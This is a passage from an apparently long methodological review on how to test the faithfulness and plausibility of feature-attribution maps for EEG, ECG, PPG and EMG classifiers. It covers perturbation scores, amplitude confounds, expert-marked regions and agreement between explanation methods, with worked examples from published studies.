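A replacement value can look like one of the classes. Suppose a classifier recognizes seizures mainly by their large amplitude. Replacing the highlighted part of a seizure with zeros makes the epoch look normal, and the seizure probability falls. Doing the same to a normal epoch leaves it looking normal, whichever part the map highlighted, so even a perfect map of a normal epoch would get a degradation score near zero.

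Baer and colleagues found this pattern in four standard time-series datasets, none of them biosignals, with two networks, five explanation methods and six kinds of replacement. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes. To expose the problem, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty:

adjusted DS = mean DS − α · Δ, with Δ = ½ · |DS₁ − DS₀| for two classes.

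The weight α is normally 1. If class 1 scores 1 and class 0 scores 0, the mean is 0.5, which looks acceptable, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. With this weight and two classes of equal size, the adjusted score equals the score of the worse class. On a car-fault dataset, a method that blanks out parts of the signal had a mean of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001, which implies scores of about 0.41 for one class and about 0 for the other.

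The mean also depends on how common each class is. If maps of seizures score 0.6 and maps of normal epochs score 0, the mean is 0.30 on a test set with equal numbers of each but 0.03 on one with 5% seizures, even though the scores within each class are the same.

A low score for one class could still mean that its maps are worse. To test this, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated eight datasets with a known feature in random noise. The feature was a step, a pulse, a sine wave or a ramp, and it was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. The maps matched the feature's known location better for class 1 in seven datasets, but they scored better on perturbation for class 0 in six. Across individual signals, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to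 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

This doesn't show which measure was wrong, since a network may need only the edge of a step, as Baer and colleagues point out. But a high degradation score is not enough to show that a map has found the feature that distinguishes the classes.

### Scores that depend on confidence

A perturbation score can also end up measuring the classifier's confidence. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two networks to recognise heartbeats that signal a risk of a dangerous rhythm. One network took an ordinary ECG trace as input, and the other took the same trace with the area under part of it coloured according to a clinical risk chart. They tested both on people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and generated explanations for the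 125 at-risk beats from the first visit.

Faithfulness, measured by altering the highlighted regions and recording the fall in predicted risk, was much higher for the colour network. For guided backpropagation, its median was 0.62, compared with −0.12 for the network that used the ordinary trace. But the colour network had recognised 85 of the 125 beats, and the other network only 23. Within the colour network, the median was 0.698 for beats it recognised and −0.092 for beats it missed. The correlation between faithfulness and the predicted probability was 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the explanation method. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network no longer scored higher, and for three methods it scored lower.

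This is expected, because a probability of 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05 but can rise by up to 0.95. Turbé and colleagues divide the drop by the starting probability, which helps, but the ratio becomes erratic when that probability is tiny. Another option is to record the score before the softmax, as *EEG-Xplain* does. In a two-class model, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the difference between the two class scores by almost the same amount as a fall from 0.5 to 0.09, even though the second fall is about 45 times as large in probability.

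Grad-CAM had a median faithfulness of 0.003 at both visits, so its maps showed almost nothing about what the colour network used. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute this to the final feature map, which is too coarse for a thin line on a page. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the breast MRI study, so neither result reliably predicts how well it will work on raw EEG.

### Running the test on biosignals

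It is better to remove segments than individual samples. Each segment should be long enough to hold the event of interest, such as a whole spindle or one wave of the heartbeat. Every method being compared, and the random ranking, should use the same segments, which removes most of the difference in edges between smooth and noisy maps. A segment's score can be the average of its samples' scores. For Grad-CAM, segments shorter than the step between map points add no detail. If neighbouring channels carry the same signal, the user should also test replacing a time window in all of them at once.

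To test maps over channels, *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) removed whole EEG channels in ten steps. Its two-class transformers gave a positive output for one class and a negative output for the other, so it removed the channels with the most positive scores first for positive decisions and those with the most negative scores first for negative ones. It also tested maps averaged over many decisions, removing channels in the same order for the entire test set. Averaged Gradient × Input maps did marginally better than random. A study that publishes only an average scalp map should test that average map too.

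As when checking a LIME map, the user needs at least two replacements that fail in different ways. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) defines three replacement rules for its patches and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. If a map beats the random ranking with one replacement but not another, the report should include both results.

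Results should be reported separately for each class, and within each class for correct and incorrect decisions. When comparing two classifiers, the user should also compare them on just the epochs that both classify correctly and with similar confidence. Results from small groups should be interpreted cautiously. The 125 beats in the epilepsy study came from 17 people, and Hutchinson and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling people instead of beats.

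LIME's scores are fitted to predict how the classifier's output changes when parts of the input are filled with a particular replacement, so a test that uses the same replacement favours LIME. If a LIME map was built with zeros, a test that fills the removed parts with segments from other epochs would be fairer. Occlusion, which blanks out one part at a time, has the same advantage when the replacements match. It had the highest faithfulness for the colour network in the epilepsy study and often the highest degradation scores in the first study by Baer and colleagues. Hutchinson and colleagues left LIME out of their scoring because its random sampling and its way of dividing the image put it on a different scale from the other methods.

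## Compare the map with physiology and with signal amplitude

Clinicians tend to judge a map by whether it highlights what they would look at themselves. This checks whether the map is plausible, which can support a claim about disease but can't establish that the classifier used the highlighted signal.

Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*, computed gradient maps for networks that read scanned and photographed ECG printouts. The maps correlated strongly with the markings of three heart-rhythm specialists (0.94 for premature ventricular beats and 0.96 for atrial flutter). Other comparisons were looser. For an abnormally slow heart rate, one map highlighted the long flat stretches between beats, while a map from a modified network highlighted the beats. The paper considers both clinically sensible because a reader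 can work out the heart rate from either. A check that accepts such different maps provides only weak evidence that a map is reliable.

Tahsin and colleagues likewise found that their Grad-CAM maps mostly covered the ECG waveform, and inferred that the classifier relies on it. But masking the borders of the image lowered the classifier's confidence almost as much as masking the centre.

A mismatch is also ambiguous, because either the map is wrong or the model uses something the expert didn't expect. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. One common rule for detecting it adds the height of an upward spike (the R wave) in lead V5 to the depth of a downward one (the S wave) in lead V1. The maps of two networks highlighted the R waves but put little emphasis on the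 S wave. The networks may not rely on the S wave, or the maps may have missed it. Removing the S wave and measuring the change in output would help to decide which.

Some expected features can't appear in a map. The main sign of left bundle branch block, another conduction delay, is that the spike lasts longer than 120 ms, and no single sample shows that duration. Wagner and colleagues therefore used TCAV to test the duration as a concept, and found that both networks used it.

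### Mark the expected region in advance

Deciding what the map should highlight before computing it prevents researchers from interpreting it too generously afterwards. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used clinical guidelines to decide this. They trained a separate CNN to detect each of four conditions, using PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead ECGs.

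A normal heartbeat starts with a small P wave, followed by the tall, narrow QRS complex, whose highest point is the R peak, and then a broader T wave. Two cardiologists marked the part of the beat that guidelines associate with each condition:

- Atrioventricular (AV) block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers: the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex.
- Ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle: the ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave.
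- Right and left bundle branch block: the QRS complex.

The QRS complex has the highest voltages in the beat, while the PR interval and ST segment have low voltages. A map that follows amplitude should therefore do well on the bundle branch blocks and badly on the other two, whatever the networks have learned.

Gumpfer and colleagues explained only correct detections. They took two beats from each recording, stretched or compressed each to 500 time steps, and kept only the positive scores. Coverage is the percentage of the total score that falls inside the marked region. Random scores had a coverage of 32 to 38%, depending on the region's length, so the researchers rescaled the results:

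normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage) × 100.

A normalised coverage of 0% is chance level, 100% is perfect, and a negative value means the map puts less of its score on the region than chance would. For ischaemia, random coverage was 38.1%. LRP-ε, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with a stabilising term ε, put only 4.6% of its score on the ST segment, so its normalised coverage was (4.6 − 38.1) / 61.9, or about −54%. The LRP-ε/SIGN variant put 63.8% there, for a normalised coverage of about 42%.

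The table shows eight of the 13 methods, plus a control that used the raw voltage as the map. The second column gives the rank correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the voltage, averaged over the four conditions. The other columns give normalised coverage in per cent.

| Map | Amplitude correlation | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle | Left bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
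| LRP-ε/SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.57 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Plain gradients | 0.07 | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
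| Raw voltage | 1.00 | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition. The exceptions were the three SIGN variants and Gradient × Input. Ischaemia was the worst condition for 12 of the 13. An average can hide a poor result on one condition, as with DeepSHAP, which averaged 44.2% despite its poor result on ischaemia. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst condition because a hospital would choose one method and use it for every condition.

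The raw voltage contains no information about any model, yet it scored 42.3% on right bundle branch block, more than SmoothGrad × SIGN. Researchers who tested only that condition could have mistaken a copy of the signal for a good explanation. But amplitude alone doesn't explain the worst failure, on ischaemia, where the raw voltage scored close to chance and LRP-ε scored far below it. LRP-ε may have scored so low partly because the researchers discarded values below 5% of a map's maximum, so a very high value at the R peak could remove all the low values in an ST segment.

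The results remained similar when the researchers moved the edges of the marked regions by 10 time steps. With 20 steps, the enlarged regions included parts of the QRS complex, and several amplitude-following methods scored above chance.

Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. But they argue that when two methods put 4.6% and 63.8% of their scores on the same segment, for the same network and recordings, "one model cannot account for both". This difference shows that the choice of method matters, but not which map is closer to what the network uses. If a network detected ischaemia mainly from the T wave, a faithful map should put little of its score on the ST segment.

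The study also covers only one network design and four conditions. The marked regions apply to all 12 leads, so a high score in a lead that cardiologists would ignore still counts. The same group developed SIGN earlier, as the paper discloses. The study tested neither LIME nor Grad-CAM.

### Why the scores follow amplitude

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose a classifier for ischaemia computes

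y = 0.2 · R + 1 · S,

where R is the voltage at the R peak and S is the voltage in the ST segment. A patient has R = 1.5 mV and S = 0.2 mV. A healthy person has the same R peak and S = 0.

| Score for the patient | R peak | ST segment | Share on ST segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.2 | 1 | 83% |
| Gradient × Input | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.2 | 1 | 83% |
| Gradient × (input − healthy beat) | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

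The model gives the ST segment five times the weight of the R peak, but Gradient × Input still scores the R peak higher because its voltage is 7.5 times that of the ST segment. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the same scores for a linear model if the reference input is zero. LIME does too if it replaces segments with zeros, so its scores can also depend on amplitude.

These scores are correct in that they add up to the output of 0.5, and setting the R peak to zero would lower the output by 0.3. However, the R peak also contributes 0.3 in the healthy person, so it can't be what distinguishes the patient. Gradient × Input compares the patient's heartbeat with a flat line, whereas a cardiologist wants to compare it with a healthy one.

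Changing the reference input brings the scores closer to that comparison. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients with a resting ECG as the reference. The two recordings have to line up in time, or subtracting one from the other will produce large false differences around every R peak.

Multiplying by the input can make scores correlate strongly with signal amplitude even if the weights are unrelated to the signal. If log|w| and log|x| are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between log|x| and log|wx| is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the ECG study, Integrated Gradients had an average rank correlation of 0.69, which is roughly what multiplication alone would produce, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Gumpfer and colleagues accept that the correlation partly results from how the scores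 are calculated, and treat the failure on ischaemia as stronger evidence.

### What SIGN changes

Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues (2023) introduced SIGN in *SIGNed explanations*. SIGN replaces the input in the multiplication with its sign, which is +1 for a positive voltage and −1 for a negative one. A score of w · x becomes w · sign(x), which no longer grows with the voltage.

A Gradient × SIGN score has the same size as a plain gradient, |w|, so the two methods have almost identical amplitude correlations in the table. They differ only in which scores are positive. A plain gradient is positive when raising the voltage would raise the class score, while a Gradient × SIGN score is positive when moving the voltage further from zero would raise it.

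The difference matters for ischaemia, which can push the ST segment above or below the baseline. If the segment is at −0.2 mV and the network's gradient there is −1, the coverage measure excludes the plain gradient because it is negative, but includes Gradient × SIGN, which is +1. This may be why coverage of the ST segment rose from 32.8% with plain gradients to 52.2% with Gradient × SIGN.

SIGN has a weakness near zero. A voltage of 0.001 mV gets the same factor as one of 1 mV, and a little noise can flip the smaller voltage's factor to −1. This could be a problem in flat parts of an ECG. EEG crosses zero many times a second, so SIGN needs to be tested separately on EEG before anyone relies on it.

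### LIME and Grad-CAM on marked heartbeats

Other ECG studies partly fill the gap left by Gumpfer and colleagues. Wagner and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM on tasks where it is fairly clear what a map should highlight. In six experiments, they trained two networks to estimate the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each lead. A map for the P-wave network, for example, should mainly highlight the P wave. Integrated Gradients and LRP instead gave the most weight to the R peak, even when the network was estimating the height of the P or T wave, and Grad-CAM behaved similarly.

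Grad-CAM multiplies by the feature maps rather than the input, but feature map values tend to be larger where the signal is larger, so its heatmaps could still track amplitude. The networks may also have used the R peak to locate the other waves, in which case highlighting it is partly correct.

The paper recommends plain gradients and reports that only they scored the target wave highest in all six experiments. This contradicts the caption of its results figure, which says that all the methods favoured the QRS complex over the target. Plain gradients also fell below chance on ischaemia in the later study by Gumpfer and colleagues.

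Grad-CAM looks much better in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022), one of the few studies to test both Grad-CAM and LIME on a biosignal. The researchers trained a CNN on eight-second, single-lead ECGs to detect premature beats, which start in either the upper or the lower chambers of the heart. Every beat in the dataset is labeled, so they knew where the abnormal ones were. They tested the explanations only on ECGs that the network classified correctly with over 90% confidence.

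| Method | Overlap with abnormal beats | Highest score on an abnormal beat | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 70.5% | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 68.4% | 0.885 |
| Plain gradients | 0.190 | 36.5% | 0.346 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 34.0% | 0.423 |
| Random | 0.109 | 18.6% | 0.004 |

Overlap is the Jaccard index between the abnormal beats and an equal number of top-scoring samples. Whole beats are easy for Grad-CAM to match because its smooth maps highlight long, continuous stretches. Integrated Gradients did almost as well on the other two measures, so its low overlap may just reflect scattered scores. The result is consistent with that of Wagner and colleagues, because a map can highlight the right beat but emphasize the wrong wave within it.

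LIME's overlap was barely above chance, but its degradation score was better than that of plain gradients. Its top-ranked windows affected the output even though they rarely matched the marked beats, so the two kinds of test need separate results. The degradation scores aren't comparable with those of Baer and colleagues, because Suh and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to run from 0 to 1.

The study lacks a raw-amplitude control. Premature beats from the lower chambers are usually broad and often tall, so using the signal itself as the map might highlight many of them. Separate results for premature beats from the upper and lower chambers would also help, because those from the upper chambers look much more like normal beats.

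LIME did worse in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026). Two experts marked the important stretches in 20 ECGs. The rank correlation with their marks was 0.01 for LIME and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. But the study ran LIME with every time step as a separate feature and only 500 altered copies, a poor setup for reasons not specific to ECG. A fair comparison would use longer segments and check LIME's stability first.

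The average Dice score, another measure of overlap, was 0.47 for Integrated Gradients. The researchers chose the cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted samples to maximise this score on the same 20 ECGs. Dice scores also need to be compared with a simple baseline. If the experts marked 31% of the signal, a map that highlighted everything would also score 0.47 (2 × 0.31 / 1.31).

Dobiczek and colleagues noticed that scores often collapsed where the voltage crossed zero, and suggested that vanishing gradients may be responsible. Multiplying by a voltage close to zero would have the same effect. They also projected the scores onto a three-dimensional model of the heart, which raised the Dice score to 0.56. The projected maps matched the experts slightly better when the diagnoses disagreed (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds the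 right signal even when the network reaches the wrong conclusion. With so few cases, the result could be due to chance, or the maps could be following the general shape of the heartbeat.

### Sleep EEG and the strength of a frequency band

For EEG, the expected region may be a place on the head, such as the area around electrodes C3 and C4 for imagined hand movement. Exact overlap is too strict a test because, with volume conduction, a map centred on a neighbouring electrode may reflect the same source. *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance* (2024), which uses Grad-CAM to rank channels, proposes a less strict measure. Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other, so a near miss gives a smaller distance than a peak on the wrong side of the head.

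Sandhu and colleagues had only one channel, so they compared their maps with the strength of each stage's characteristic frequency band over time, using delta waves for deep sleep (N3). The table gives the average rank correlations for Sleep-EDF, a dataset of 20 healthy adults.

| Method | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.092 | 0.118 | 0.204 | 0.290 | 0.199 |
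| SHAP | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| Plain gradients | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.121 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

Sandhu and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients is the most clinically aligned of the five methods, but this measure favours maps that follow amplitude. Delta waves dominate the EEG in deep sleep (N3), so their strength is close to the overall amplitude of the signal. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT all multiply by the signal, and they ranked in the top three for N3. Sandhu and colleagues concede that some of the correlation may come from this link.

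A map that follows amplitude could still be correct. If a classifier recognised deep sleep by adding up the squared voltages, its gradient at each sample would be 2x, and Gradient × Input would give 2x². That map would follow amplitude because the classifier relies on amplitude. But the plain-gradient map, 2|x|, would also follow amplitude, and the plain-gradient result for N3 was only 0.005. This suggests that much of the agreement with amplitude comes from multiplying the gradient by the input, although Integrated Gradients also differs from the plain gradient in averaging gradients along a path.

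Results from the second dataset, DREAMT, raise further doubts. The researchers grouped its 100 participants by the severity of their sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and trained a separate network for each group.

| Apnoea group | F1 score for N3 | Integrated Gradients, N3 correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.2% | 0.314 |
| Mild | 38.5% | 0.197 |
| Moderate | 35.1% | 0.268 |
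| Severe | 47.8% | 0.222 |

The network that was worst at recognising deep sleep had the highest correlation, above the 0.290 on Sleep-EDF, where the F1 score was 86.9%. Sandhu and colleagues interpret the drop from 0.314 to 0.222 as a loss of explanation quality in severe apnoea. But they also note that delta waves are less prominent in this group, so the drop could equally reflect a change in the EEG itself.

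The paper states that its example figures show the correctly classified epochs with the highest correlations. The wake example from the normal group has a correlation of 0.385, compared with a group average of 0.086.

Grad-CAM's near-zero results are only weak evidence against it. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that its map points are too widely spaced to follow rapid changes. A faithful map also need not follow the signal's strength in the chosen frequency band.

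### Score the raw amplitude and a random network

Sandhu and colleagues leave amplitude baselines and randomisation tests to future work. Both are quick to run, since the user only has to put different maps through the same scoring:

1. Use the absolute voltage of the epoch as the map.
2. Compute the map again with the same method after randomising the network's weights.
3. Use the trained network's map of a different epoch from the same person and sleep stage.

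If the voltage matches the expected signal as well as the real map does, the agreement is no evidence about the network. A high score for the random network means training contributed little to the agreement. The third control, like the floor in the weight test, shows how much of the agreement is not specific to the epoch.

In deep sleep, the raw voltage could easily correlate with slow-wave strength better than the map does. For a pure slow wave whose strength drifts up and down, typically by a factor of about 1.6, the correlation between the logarithms of absolute voltage and strength is 0.48. The correlation is limited because the voltage passes through zero in every cycle, even when the wave is strong. Real EEG is messier, and a rank correlation would differ somewhat, but 0.48 is well above the best value in the sleep study.

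The user can also estimate how much agreement remains after accounting for amplitude. Let r be the correlation between the map and the expected signal, a the correlation between the map and the amplitude, and b the correlation between the expected signal and the amplitude. The partial correlation is

(r − a · b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With r = 0.29, b = 0.48 and an invented value of 0.6 for a, the corrected value is 0.002 / 0.70, or about 0.003, so the apparent agreement would vanish. But if the classifier does use amplitude, the correction also removes genuine agreement. A clearly positive result is therefore more informative than one near zero.

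A more direct check is to double the voltage in part of the epoch, keeping the enlarged signal within the range of the training data. If the scores in that part roughly double but the network's output hardly changes, the map reflects amplitude there.

### PPG, EMG and other wearable signals

Quantified checks are much rarer for wearable signals than for ECG. The most detailed one for PPG is in *Explainability Metrics of Deep Convolutional Networks for Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment*, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021). They trained two networks to detect recordings spoiled by artefacts, one on PPG signals and the other on images of the signals. One person marked the artefacts in 825 test segments of 30 seconds each, and the researchers measured how much of each map's score fell inside the marks.

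| Method | Signal network | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Both networks were more than 98% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between the columns. However, the values have no fixed chance level. A uniform map would score 0.50 if artefacts filled half of an average segment. A second measure avoids this problem by testing how well the scores separate marked from unmarked samples, with 0.5 as chance. For the signal network, this measure was 0.81 for guided backpropagation, 0.65 for DeepSHAP and 0.61 for Integrated Gradients.

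Guided backpropagation scored best on both measures for this network, even though it failed the randomisation tests on photographs. It may highlight irregular stretches of signal whether or not the network uses them. Motion artefacts in PPG can be much larger than the pulse, so the raw amplitude might score well too. Zhang and colleagues did not run a randomisation test on this network or compare the maps with raw amplitude.

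They trained 25 more networks on different amounts of data and compared the maps with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the share of the score inside the marks was 0.48, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some networks with over 90% accuracy had maps that were scattered or concentrated on clean signal. Others labelled nearly everything as clean, but their maps still highlighted the artefacts, so a plausible map does not guarantee that the classifier works.

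Some systems measure the pulse from a video of the face. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) found no quantitative test of faithfulness in earlier explanation studies of such systems. One of those studies had shown that a network sometimes responded to red clothing. A later study of RhythmFormer, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026), measures plausibility as the share of a map that falls on facial skin. It measures faithfulness separately, by altering groups of pixels and checking whether those with higher scores have larger effects. The share on skin also needs to be compared with the share expected by chance, because a face can fill much of the picture.

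Comparable studies are hard to find for EMG. The raw-amplitude control would be especially important for these signals because their amplitude generally grows as a muscle works harder. In a hand-gesture classifier, a map that only copied the signal's amplitude would highlight the active muscles and look convincing. A harder test would compare gestures that use the same muscles at similar strength but in a different order, since amplitude alone would no longer indicate the right answer.

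## Repeat across methods, people and retrained models

Most of the checks so far apply to maps from one explanation method and one trained network. Repeating the explanation under changed conditions shows how much the result depends on them. There are four useful repetitions, and a poor match means something different in each. (LIME has to be stable across random seeds first, or its own sampling noise will blur every comparison.)

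| Repeat with | If the maps differ, the likely causes are |
|---|---|
| Another explanation method, same network | At least one map is wrong, or the methods answer different questions |
| The same network design, retrained | The two networks use different evidence, or the method is unstable |
| Another person or session | The brain signals differ, or the network treats them differently |
| A slightly shifted or noisier copy of the epoch | The explanation is unstable, provided the network's output stayed the same |

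### Seven methods on the same EEG networks

*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared seven gradient-based methods on two CNNs, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN. The three datasets covered imagined movements, the brain's response to feedback about errors, and drowsiness in a driving simulator. The researchers explained 900 to 1,000 epochs from each of the first two and 1,100 from the third.

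They ran two tests on each map. In the first, they zeroed a short stretch of one channel, repeated this 100 times at random places, and correlated each stretch's total score with the change in the network's output. In the second, they zeroed the highest-scoring samples first and tracked the probability of the predicted class.

Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP had median correlations between 0.4 and 1, and deleting less than 10% of the data brought the average probability below 0.2. Plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation had medians mostly around 0 and did no better than random scores in most conditions. The study did not include LIME or Grad-CAM.

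Cui and colleagues explain the split with a linear model. In that model, the scores from all four methods in the better group equal the change in output when an input is set to zero, whereas plain gradients don't depend on the voltage. The good results are therefore partly due to the methods and the test both comparing the signal with zero. They don't show that the four methods would predict the effect of a more realistic replacement just as well.

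The four methods also aren't four independent witnesses, since LRP and Gradient × Input give identical scores on InterpretableCNN.

#### Testing the map of a single epoch

Even the better methods were unreliable on some epochs. With the longest deletions, the correlations for imagined movement ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. For drowsiness they stayed between 0.8 and 1. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend testing every map that someone will interpret on its own:

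1. Normalise the scores, remove those below a threshold, and smooth the rest with a short moving average.
2. Run the correlation test on the original, unsmoothed map.
3. Delete the parts that remain highlighted after smoothing, and separately the top channels, and record the new class probability.
4. Print these results beside the map, and reject the map if they are poor.

In one example that supports this procedure, the two networks gave similar-looking maps of the same imagined-movement epoch. For EEGNet, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.89, and deleting the highlighted 7% of the data lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0. For InterpretableCNN, the correlations were 0.09 to 0.59, and deleting the top channel, CP3, raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98. Anyone who saw only the InterpretableCNN map would have concluded that CP3 caused the decision.

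The researchers set the threshold by hand, so anyone using the procedure should fix it before looking at the maps. The procedure also needs a comparison with random deletion of the same amount of data, which the printed report lacks. In the drowsiness example, deleting the highlighted 28% of the data lowered the probability from 1.0 to 0.28, but deleting a random 28% might also have lowered it a lot.

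Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, found the same problem in synthetic time series. Corrupting the 15% of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the class score by 0.66 on average, on a normalised scale. But in two of their four examples the score barely changed, and the highlighted points were scattered over the whole signal. They recommend plotting the distribution of the drops as well as the mean. A small drop doesn't always mean a bad map, because some signals are so far from the decision boundary that corrupting them changes the score little.

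### Which methods agreed about depression

In May 2026, Šarčević and Frid compared five explanation methods on their depression classifier, which identified 91% of people correctly. For each method, they ranked the 19 electrodes by averaging the absolute scores over time, then over each person's epochs, and finally over five networks trained on different subsets of people.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of electrodes and checks whether two methods put them in the same order:

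τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The 19 electrodes form 171 pairs, and the tau of 0.93 between Integrated Gradients and "GradCAM" (in effect, Gradient × Input) means that the two methods ordered only about six of those pairs differently.

The tau of 0.89 between Integrated Gradients and permutation importance is better evidence because permutation importance uses no gradients. It shuffles one channel between epochs and measures the change in the class probability. The researchers had also rescaled every channel, so simple amplitude differences between electrodes are less likely to explain the agreement.

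DeepSHAP was the exception. Its tau against the other methods was 0.36 to 0.44, meaning that roughly 48 to 55 electrode pairs were in the opposite order. Šarčević and Frid attribute this to the different assumptions behind Shapley values. The reference input may matter as much. DeepSHAP compared each epoch with 40 random training epochs, whereas the standard version of Integrated Gradients used a zero signal, although a second version with a noise reference gave similar rankings. DeepSHAP's scores were also the most evenly spread over the electrodes, and small changes can easily reorder nearly equal scores.

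The paper combines the five rankings into a consensus that ranks T6, O2 and F4 highest. But three of the five rankings were nearly identical, so the consensus counts much the same evidence three times.

### What agreement can and can't show

Researchers often treat agreement between methods as confirmation. It is confirmation only if the methods would make different mistakes. Suppose each method's map is the sum of three unrelated parts: the correct scores with a variance of 1, the signal's amplitude with a variance of 4, and the method's own random error with a variance of 1. Then the correlation between two such maps is

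(1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.83,

but the correlation of each with the correct scores is only 1/√6, or 0.41. Adding more methods barely helps. Averaging a very large number of them removes the random errors and leaves the amplitude, so the correlation with the correct scores can't rise above 1/√5, or 0.45. A second method is more informative if it doesn't multiply by the voltage or use the same reference input. LIME with zeros is therefore a poor check on Integrated Gradients with zeros.

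Disagreement between maps is more informative than agreement, and it limits how good both maps can be. If two maps correlate at r with each other, they can't both correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with the correct scores. At r = 0, at least one map's correlation with the correct scores is about 0.71 or lower. The limit also holds for rank correlations.

*Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* (Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues, 2022) compared Integrated Gradients, with a reference of zeros, to Shapley value sampling on three EEG datasets. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.93 for deep sleep but 0.18 for stage N1, and −0.04 for seizure-free epochs in one type of network. In the last case the limit is 0.69.

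The practical consequences were clearest for a network that distinguished people with alcoholism from controls. Under Shapley sampling, many electrodes that supported one class counted against the other, as one would expect with two classes. Integrated Gradients gave similar maps for both groups. Kawai and colleagues treat Shapley sampling as the truth, which their data can't establish, but the disagreement is reason enough not to publish either map without further tests. Their corrected version of Integrated Gradients had correlations of 0.96 or more with Shapley sampling in the simpler networks. However, the correction is derived from the Shapley values of ten epochs, so this agreement isn't independent evidence.

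Two explanations of the same epoch can differ and both be right if the methods measure different things, as plain gradients and Integrated Gradients do. The limit above applies only when the two methods are meant to measure the same thing. Deleting the parts of the signal on which they disagree is the quickest way to find out which one predicts the network's behaviour.

### Retrain the network

Because a network starts from random weights, two training runs on the same data can produce different solutions. If C3 and C4 both show the spindle, one run may rely on C3 and the other on C4. The two maps then differ, although both maps are accurate. This difference undermines a claim that C3 is special to the disease or sleep stage, which should hold after retraining, but not a claim about what one particular network uses.

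Before comparing maps from retrained models, the user should compare the models' predictions. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) trained five network designs, with five random seeds each, to recognise which vowel a person was hearing. Accuracy was around 20%, close to chance. Two runs of the same design gave the same answer on a median of 5.7 to 24.6% of trials, depending on the design. Comparing maps from these networks would be pointless because the maps would mostly explain different decisions. With better networks, the user should compare maps only for epochs that both runs assign to the same class.

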